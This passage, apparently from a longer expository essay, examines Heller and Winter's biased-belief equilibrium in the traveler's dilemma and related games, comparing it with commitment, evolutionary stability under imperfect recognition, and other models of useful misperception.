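So two claims of 99 meet the strong requirements when the bonus is 2, but the belief that supports them is less natural. It is also not wishful thinking, since Lucy wrongly thinks that Pete often claims 97 and therefore expects $98.33, less than the $99 she receives.

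### Why the level-1 belief does not do the same work

Heller and Winter suggest that their concept can help explain why level-1 behaviour is advantageous in the long run. Two level-1 players with a top anchor both claim 99, but their beliefs differ from those in the proof.

A level-1 player's certainty that her opponent will claim 100 comes from the anchor and doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so it is a blind belief. If Lucy and Pete both hold it, they each claim 99 and earn $99. But suppose Pete comes to see Lucy accurately. He then claims 98, as a level-2 player would, and gets $100, while Lucy still claims 99 and gets $96. This is the only equilibrium of the new biased game, so Pete is certain to gain from the change, and the pair of level-1 beliefs fails even the weak version.

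The table shows what Lucy claims in reply to various real claims of Pete's under each belief.

| Pete's real claim | Level-1 belief | Half of the 99s seen as 100s | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 98 or 99 | 98 |
| 98 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| 97 | 99 | 96 | 96 |
| 50 | 99 | 49 | 49 |

Heller and Winter's player differs from a player with accurate beliefs only when her opponent claims 99 or mixes that claim with others. Against an opponent who always claims less, she is as hard to exploit as an unbiased player. A level-1 player never reacts to what her opponent does. The mathematical result therefore supports the stability of a player who claims 99 as long as her opponent does and stops as soon as the opponent undercuts her, but not the stability of level-1 thinking in itself.

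Someone who sees only a single claim of 99 cannot tell these two players apart. But if each learned that her opponent sometimes claims 98, only the level-1 player would keep claiming 99.

### The same mechanism in other games

Heller and Winter also apply their concept to price competition. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, customers are spread evenly along it, and each customer buys where the price plus the cost of travel is lower. Travelling the whole street costs 1, and prices can range from 0 to 3. A shop's best reply to a price p is (p + 1)/2 for any p below 3, and in the only Nash equilibrium both shops charge 1 and earn 1/2.

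Now suppose each shopkeeper perceives a rival's price p between 0.5 and 2 as 2p − 1, which exaggerates its distance from 1. The best reply to 2p − 1 is p, so she matches her rival's real price. She perceives any price above 2 as 3 and replies with 2. Two such shopkeepers can both charge 2 and earn 1 each, twice as much as in the Nash equilibrium. If one charges less, the other matches her price and both earn less. If one charges more than 2, the other stays at 2 and takes customers from her.

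Heller and Winter prove a general result for games like this one, in which a higher choice by one player benefits the other and raises the other's best reply. In their proof, players with distorted beliefs ignore good news and overreact to bad news. In the shops' case, the rival does not respond to a price rise above 2 but responds fully to a price cut.

No bias can help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Heller and Winter prove that if one choice is strictly best for a player whatever the other does, even the weak version permits only Nash equilibria. A false belief works by changing what its holder does, but a suspect who does best by incriminating the other in every case will do so whatever she believes. The same applies to a traveler's dilemma with only the claims 1 and 2, but adding a third claim is enough to let bias help. With claims of 1, 2 and 3 and a bonus of 2, two players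 who mistake half of each other's 2s for 3s can both claim 2, by the same proof as before.

A similar argument applies to the variant of the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, in which Heller and Winter add a third choice, to withdraw, that leaves both players with nothing. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose each player mistakes the other's cooperation for withdrawal. Every choice pays zero against an opponent who withdraws, so cooperating is a best reply. As with the claims of 98 and 99, each player is indifferent between cooperating and exploiting the other, but if the other defects with any probability, defecting becomes the only best reply. The deviator therefore ends up with at most 1.

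### Larger bonuses

Heller and Winter work through the traveler's dilemma only for a bonus of 2. The calculations below use the same game and tests, but Heller and Winter did not make them.

Suppose again that Lucy mistakes some share of Pete's 99s for 100s, and that he always claims 99. She believes that claiming 99 rather than 98 earns her $1 more when he claims 100 and R − 1 less when he claims 99. So 99 is a best reply only if she perceives 100 with a probability of at least (R − 1)/R. A larger bonus makes undercutting more profitable, so this threshold rises from one-half for a bonus of 2 to two-thirds for a bonus of 3 and 80% for a bonus of 5. With Goeree and Holt's large bonus of 180, the same formula gives 99.4% for the claim one below the top.

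Besides involving a larger distortion, this construction is no longer a strong equilibrium when R is 3 and Lucy perceives two-thirds of Pete's 99s as 100s. If Pete claims 97 a tenth of the time and 99 otherwise, Lucy perceives a 10% chance of 97, a 30% chance of 99 and a 60% chance of 100. She expects to average $100.30 by claiming either 98 or 99, and $99.70 by claiming 97, so 99 is still a best reply. Pete collects $100 when he claims 97 and $99 when he claims 99, so he averages $99.10, which is more than the $99 he would get by always claiming 99.

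Lucy doesn't react to a claim of 97 because it is lower than both 98 and 99, so the two claims are equally bad for her and she has no reason to switch between them. With a bonus of 2 this did no harm, since undercutting 99 with 97 paid only $99, the same as matching it. With any larger bonus, claiming 97 against 99 pays more than $99.

Pete must also be willing to mix 97 and 99, so he needs a belief that makes both claims best replies. With a bonus of 3, he could believe, whatever Lucy really does, that she claims 97 with probability 3/9, 99 with probability 1/9 and 100 with probability 5/9. Similar beliefs exist for larger bonuses. The table gives the most that Pete can gain by mixing 97 with 99 without making Lucy abandon 99.

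| Bonus R | Perceived chance of 100 that Lucy needs | Largest share of 97s she tolerates | Pete's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | $99.00 |
| 3 | 67% | 25% | $99.25 |
| 5 | 80% | 17% | $99.50 |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | $99.73 |
| 50 | 98% | 2% | $99.94 |

Pete's gain from this mixture is always less than a dollar. With a larger bonus, he gains more from each claim of 97, but Lucy also loses more, so she tolerates fewer of them. As with the 60% share, the deviation rules out only the strong version, because Pete could also settle on claiming 99 every time.

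The failure of one belief does not rule out others. With a bonus of 3, suppose Lucy gives a weight of 1/9 to Pete's real strategy, 3/9 to a claim of 97 and 5/9 to a claim of 100. This belief is monotone by the strict rule. If Pete really claims 99, she expects $99 from each of 96, 97 and 99, and less from any other claim. If he ever claims 96, 97 or 98, she expects more from 96 than from 99. She always expects more from 96 than from 98, so she never claims 98. So whenever Pete undercuts 99 in a way that would otherwise profit him, Lucy drops to 97 or lower, and he can earn at most $99 against such a claim.

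Two claims of 99 can therefore satisfy the strong version with a bonus of 3, but this does not show whether they can do so with larger bonuses. The belief is also harder to imagine in real players than simple optimism about one's opponent, because Lucy hardly attends to what Pete does, yet her reply depends on the little she notices.

### How biased beliefs compare with ordinary commitment

A blind belief ties a player to a strategy, much as a public promise would, so one can compare its value with that of ordinary commitment. Suppose Lucy can commit to a single claim, which Pete sees before he chooses his. He then claims $1 less than she does, and with a bonus of $2 she gets $3 less than her claim. Her best choice is 100, which gives her $97 and Pete $101.

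Lucy does worse with the blind level-1 belief than with that promise, because the belief commits her to claiming 99 instead of 100. She then gets $96 against an unbiased Pete.

A player can do better with a different blind belief. Heller and Winter prove that every game has a biased-belief equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and the other has accurate beliefs. The stubborn player's blind belief leads her to play the strategy she would most like to commit to, among those that are a best reply to some strategy of her opponent. In the Cournot market, she produces 1/2 and her rival produces 1/4.

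In the traveler's dilemma, the best commitment in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* is an equal mixture of 100, 99 and 97. No belief can lead Lucy, the stubborn player, to claim 100, so her strategy lowers each claim by one, to an equal mixture of 99, 98 and 96. She is willing to mix these claims if she is certain that Pete claims 97, 99 and 100 with probability 2/7 each and 96 with probability 1/7. One of Pete's best replies to her mixture is 98, which gives both players an average of $97.33.

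| Arrangement, with a bonus of 2 | Lucy gets | Pete gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe the other will claim 1 | $1 | $1 |
| Lucy has the blind level-1 belief, Pete sees accurately | $96 | $100 |
| Lucy binds herself to 100 | $97 | $101 |
| Lucy has the best blind belief, Pete sees accurately | $97.33 | $97.33 |
| Lucy binds herself to an equal mixture of 100, 99 and 97 | $98.33 | $98.33 |
| Both mistake half of the other's 99s for 100s | $99 | $99 |

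Two players with the right bias each earn more than a player who can commit to any strategy she likes. If Lucy commits to a strategy before Pete moves, he can take advantage of it, so she has to mix in some lower claims to make undercutting less attractive. With the bias, she claims 99 against an opponent who claims 99 and less against one who undercuts her. This response makes undercutting less attractive without requiring her to commit to lower claims in advance.

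## What the stability result requires and what it leaves unexplained

Nobody chooses to mistake half of an opponent's claims of 99 for claims of 100, so Heller and Winter must explain how people come to hold such beliefs and keep them. Their main explanation is evolutionary, in that useful beliefs spread because people copy those who do well. This process can protect mutual claims of 99 only if players recognise opponents who think differently, which they cannot do in an anonymous experiment.

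### How useful beliefs could spread

Heller and Winter imagine two large populations, with each member playing against a random member of the other. Everyone in a population starts with the same biased-belief function. Now and then a few people, the mutants, acquire a different one through error or experiment. Their opponents can tell that they are different, though not what they believe, and both sides gradually adjust until each makes a best reply to what it perceives. Meanwhile, newcomers slowly join, and each copies the beliefs of a mentor in her own population. Newcomers are more likely to choose mentors who earn more real money.

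Heller and Winter illustrate the process with a game in which two partners choose how hard to work. The same steps apply to the traveler's dilemma with claims from 1 to 100 and a bonus of 2. Suppose most people have the half-and-half bias and claim 99, and a few mutants with accurate beliefs appear. Their opponents claim 99 at first, so the mutants learn to claim 98 and earn $100. The opponents respond with 97, the mutants with 96, and so on until both claim 1 in these matches. The mutants now earn $1 while the rest of their population earns $99, so hardly any newcomers copy them.

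The mutants are a dollar ahead until their opponents first respond, and behind from then on. If newcomers copied successful people before that first response, accurate beliefs would spread. The argument therefore holds only if play adjusts faster than beliefs change.

Heller and Winter do not model these changes over time. Instead they adapt a definition of stability that Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published in 2007 for preferences. In that theory, people act on their preferences, but their numbers grow according to what they actually earn. A population is stable if a small enough group of mutants never earns more than the existing members, whichever equilibrium the mutants and their opponents settle into. Heller and Winter replace preferences with monotone biased beliefs and use two populations instead of one. They prove that a pair of populations, each with a single shared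 belief, is stable in this sense exactly when it forms a strong biased-belief equilibrium.

This definition allows mutants who do as well as everyone else. A level-1 player with a top anchor also claims 99 and earns $99 in this population, so selection does not work against her belief, and it could become common by chance. A mutant in the other population who always claims 98 would then earn $100 from level-1 players, who still claim 99, and $95 from players with Heller and Winter's bias, who drop to 97. He earns more than the rest of his population once level-1 players make up more than four-fifths of his opponents. Heller and Winter note that resisting mutants in both populations at once would require a stricter definition.

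They also offer a reading in which people choose someone else's beliefs rather than their own. Suppose Lucy and Pete each send a representative to fill in the form, chosen for his or her beliefs. The representatives can see each other's biases and make best replies to what they perceive. The weak version of biased-belief equilibrium is equivalent to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this two-stage game, in which the choices at both stages are best replies. Stricter conditions on the game give the main and strong versions. This reading suits firms that hire managers better than travelers who fill in their own forms. It also depends on recognition, because an optimistic representative helps Lucy only if Pete's representative can see the optimism.

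### How often players must recognise a mutant

Heller and Winter suggest that people reveal their beliefs through social cues and messages before play. Someone who follows an ideology, reads one-sided news or is plainly naive may be easy to identify. In an appendix, they let recognition be imperfect, so that a player recognises a mutant with probability p and otherwise plays as she would against anyone else.

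In some games the advantage of a false belief fades gradually as p falls. In the Cournot market, a stubborn firm that faces an accurate rival produces 1/(3 − p) in equilibrium. If p is one-half, the firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.12, between the 1/9 it would earn without recognition and the 1/8 with certain recognition. For price competition and similar games, Heller and Winter prove that cooperative outcomes remain stable if p is close enough to 1. They do not work out how close p must be in the traveler's dilemma, but it can be calculated from their definitions.

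Suppose Pete always claims 98 because he is certain that his opponents will claim 99. An opponent who does not recognise him claims 99, and Pete gets $100. An opponent who recognises him knows he will claim 98 and claims 97, so Pete gets $95. If p is the probability that an opponent recognises him, his average payoff is 100 − 5p dollars, which is more than $99 when p is less than one in five.

No other mutant can profit at a higher recognition rate, so one in five is the exact threshold for Heller and Winter's bias. For example, a mutant who mixes 98 and 99 equally earns $99.50 when unrecognized and at most $97 when recognized, so it breaks even at the same rate. A larger bonus R makes undercutting more profitable. For the mutant who always claims 98, it raises the threshold to (R − 1)/(2R + 1), which is 36% with a bonus of 5 and almost half with a bonus of 50.

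Other beliefs could lower the threshold but not remove it. The harshest response to a recognised mutant is to claim 1, which leaves him with −$1. Even then, he gains by claiming 98 if opponents recognise him less than about 1% of the time. If opponents never recognise mutants, no pair of beliefs can keep both players at 99. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya had found the same for preferences. If players cannot observe their opponents' preferences, an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium is not stable.

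However, level-1 players can gain an advantage even if opponents rarely recognise them. Suppose everyone has accurate beliefs and claims 1, and a level-1 mutant arrives who claims 99. Opponents who recognise her claim 98, which gives her $96, and the rest claim 1, which gives her −$1. If the probability of recognition, p, is above about 2%, she earns more on average than the $1 the other players earn against each other. This supports Heller and Winter's suggestion that level-1 behaviour can bring a strategic advantage, even though a pair of level-1 players is not stable. But if her opponents are certain that everyone claims 1 and ignore all signs to the contrary, she gets −$1 every time.

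The quality of the cue matters as well as how often people notice it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can upset a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switched alone would do worse, if the signal fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that every strict equilibrium remains stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Both players claiming 1 is a strict equilibrium. If one opponent in a thousand is a level-1 player and a cue only doubles that chance to 0.2%, a player with accurate beliefs should still claim 1, because claiming 98 is better only when the chance of facing a level-1 player is above about 2%.

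### Anonymous play and the fear of being found out

In a typical laboratory game, players sit at computers and never learn who their opponents are, so recognition is impossible. Someone who expects a claim of 99 can claim 98 without provoking a response. The stability result therefore does not apply directly to such a game. It can help explain high claims there only if players bring beliefs they formed elsewhere.

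Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, make the case for this most explicitly, although their theory concerns a different belief. They argue that in daily life other people often notice when someone plans to act selfishly, because the person looks guilty or word gets out. People get used to this, they say, and carry the expectation into the laboratory, where it is "arguably inappropriate". They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and co-authors, in which people overestimated how well others could read them and liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They also cite work by David Rand and colleagues, in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, as if cooperation were a habit.

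A habit from daily life should be fairly stable, but high claims largely disappear when the bonus is large, so the habit would have to depend on how risky high claims are. A simpler possibility is that a habit of claiming near the top lasts because it costs little. With a bonus of 2, a player who undercuts a claim of 99 gains only a dollar, so selection against the habit would be slow even without recognition.

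The predictions of Capraro and Halpern's own model do depend on the bonus. Suppose Lucy intends to make the top claim. She thinks that if she changed her mind, Pete would detect it with probability α and make the lowest claim. Otherwise, she expects him to make the top claim with probability β and the lowest claim with probability 1 − β. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, a player with beliefs of this kind cooperates if αβb > c.

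Their definitions apply to Goeree and Holt's game, where claims range from 180 to 300 cents. Lucy has no reason to undercut 300 by one cent if she thinks the chance of detection is at least 3% when the bonus is 5 cents, or at least 37% when it is 180 cents. She must also have no reason to drop to 180. If she thinks the chance of detection is 50%, this requires her to believe that Pete is at least 4% likely to claim 300 when the bonus is 5 cents, and at least 86% likely when it is 180 cents.

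Capraro and Halpern's model can therefore explain the many claims of exactly 300, because the top claim can be Lucy's best choice if she thinks her own claim may change Pete's. Heller and Winter's theory cannot explain them, because no belief makes the top claim a best reply. But Capraro and Halpern assume that Lucy starts out intending to make the top claim, and that Pete will choose either the top or the bottom. They made the second assumption mainly to simplify the calculations.

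### Gaining from a reputation for carelessness

In Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues' *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, players benefit from changing what they want, or how carefully they choose, rather than what they believe. Each person learns over a lifetime which "persona" brings the most real benefit once others respond to it, so no mutants or mentors are necessary.

Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma* describes the simplest such persona, a player who chooses at random and whose opponent knows it. The table shows the average payoffs this would produce in Basu's version, where claims range from 2 to 100 and the bonus is 2. The amounts follow from the payoff rule, and Lucy's is listed first. A rational player who faces a random one claims 97.

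| | Pete is rational | Pete claims at random |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy is rational | $2, $2 | $49.08, $52.80 |
| Lucy claims at random | $52.80, $49.08 | $34.50, $34.50 |

The random player earns more than the rational opponent, who has to claim a high number to profit from random claims. If these were the only two personas, the stable arrangement would be one player of each kind, because if both players had the same persona, either would gain by switching to the other one.

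Wolpert and colleagues report that personas explain experimental data from the traveler's dilemma. They model personas with different degrees of carelessness using the same formula as logit equilibrium, so these personas cannot produce the spike at 300 either.

Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on honest signals. If Lucy could pretend to be careless and then choose carefully, Pete would stop believing her, and both would return to the Nash equilibrium. They also acknowledge that it is especially hard to explain how players learn each other's personas in anonymous games that they play only once. In the published version, they mention behaviour, body language and tone of voice as signals, but an anonymous opponent at a computer can observe none of these before a single simultaneous choice.

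### Indirect evidence for useful biases

Heller and Winter report no experiment on the traveler's dilemma. They compare their general predictions with findings from other games, beginning with a 2009 study by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens. People in that study cooperated more when a higher choice by one player gave the other a reason to choose higher too, as in the traveler's dilemma, than when it gave the other a reason to choose lower. Heller and Winter's theory predicts this difference, but so does a simpler account. If some people cooperate, whatever their reason, a selfish player with accurate beliefs will move towards their choices in the first kind of game and away from them in the second.

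The theory also predicts wishful thinking in both kinds of game, and Heller and Winter cite four studies as support. These studies, which include *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, found wishful thinking to be common but very uneven. A general tendency towards optimism would fit that evidence equally well.

A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that players will be pessimistic in games where one player's best reply rises with the other's choice while the other's best reply falls. This can happen when one firm sets a price and its rival sets a quantity. General optimism would not produce this pessimism. Heller and Winter cite evidence that wishful thinking disappears in some settings, but none that people become pessimistic in these games.

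Studies of players' forecasts give more direct evidence about distorted beliefs. Heller and Winter cite a 2009 experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang in which players' forecasts of their opponents' choices were systematically biased and less accurate than outside observers' forecasts. This fits the idea that having a stake in a game distorts beliefs about it, but does not show that the distortion benefits the player.

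As a sharper test, Heller and Winter propose asking players what they believe about their own opponent and about someone in the same role who is playing against somebody else. Their theory predicts that beliefs about the second person will be more accurate. In the traveler's dilemma, Lucy should overestimate the chance that her opponent Pete will claim 100, but not the chance that a traveler playing against someone else will.

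### Whether the belief could survive experience

If Lucy claims 99 and receives $99, she can work out that Pete also claimed 99, since she would have received $101 if he had claimed 100. Under Heller and Winter's bias, she expects $101 half the time. If she played ten rounds and received $99 in every one, the chance of that happening, according to her belief, would be about 1 in 1,024.

Heller and Winter accept that learning may correct a belief when the evidence against it is clear. They also discuss self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs must agree with the actions they observe. In two-player games where each player moves once, this condition leaves only the Nash equilibria. For both players to claim 99, they must therefore keep misreading each other despite the payoffs they receive.

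He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study errors that persist even though people learn. Each person has a model that allows only some beliefs about the game and the other players. She adopts the allowed belief that best fits her data and makes the best choice given that belief. Models then succeed or fail according to the actual payoffs they bring. He and Libgober give conditions under which a correct model can lose only to a wrong model that allows several beliefs, so that its holders can still learn from their data. A fixed belief, such as a level-1 player's, leaves no room for such learning.

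They apply the theory to firms that misjudge how demand responds to price and to the centipede game, but not to the traveler's dilemma. Still, their approach suggests a more natural origin for Heller and Winter's bias. Suppose Lucy is convinced that at least as many people claim 100 as claim 99, but is otherwise willing to learn. If she sees only claims of 99, the best-fitting belief her conviction allows is that half of people claim 99 and half claim 100. If she sees only claims of 98, she can believe exactly that. As long as nobody claims 100, her best-fitting belief is the one that Heller and Winter's formula gives. So the exact half in the formula need not be a coincidence, but this explanation still requires that Lucy never question her conviction.

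A new way of thinking also has to become established. He and Libgober find that newcomers who hold it may do well against existing players only when the newcomers are numerous, because what people infer depends on whom they meet. An earlier version of their work, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), examines how the outcome depends on people's tendency to meet others like themselves.

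Such a tendency would help Heller and Winter's bias to spread. A biased player claims 1 and earns $1, the same as everybody else, when her opponent has accurate beliefs and recognises her bias. She earns $99 only when she meets someone who shares it. In Rubinstein's samples, at least twice as many people claimed 300 as 299, so the belief that the top claim is at least as common as the one below it would have been correct.
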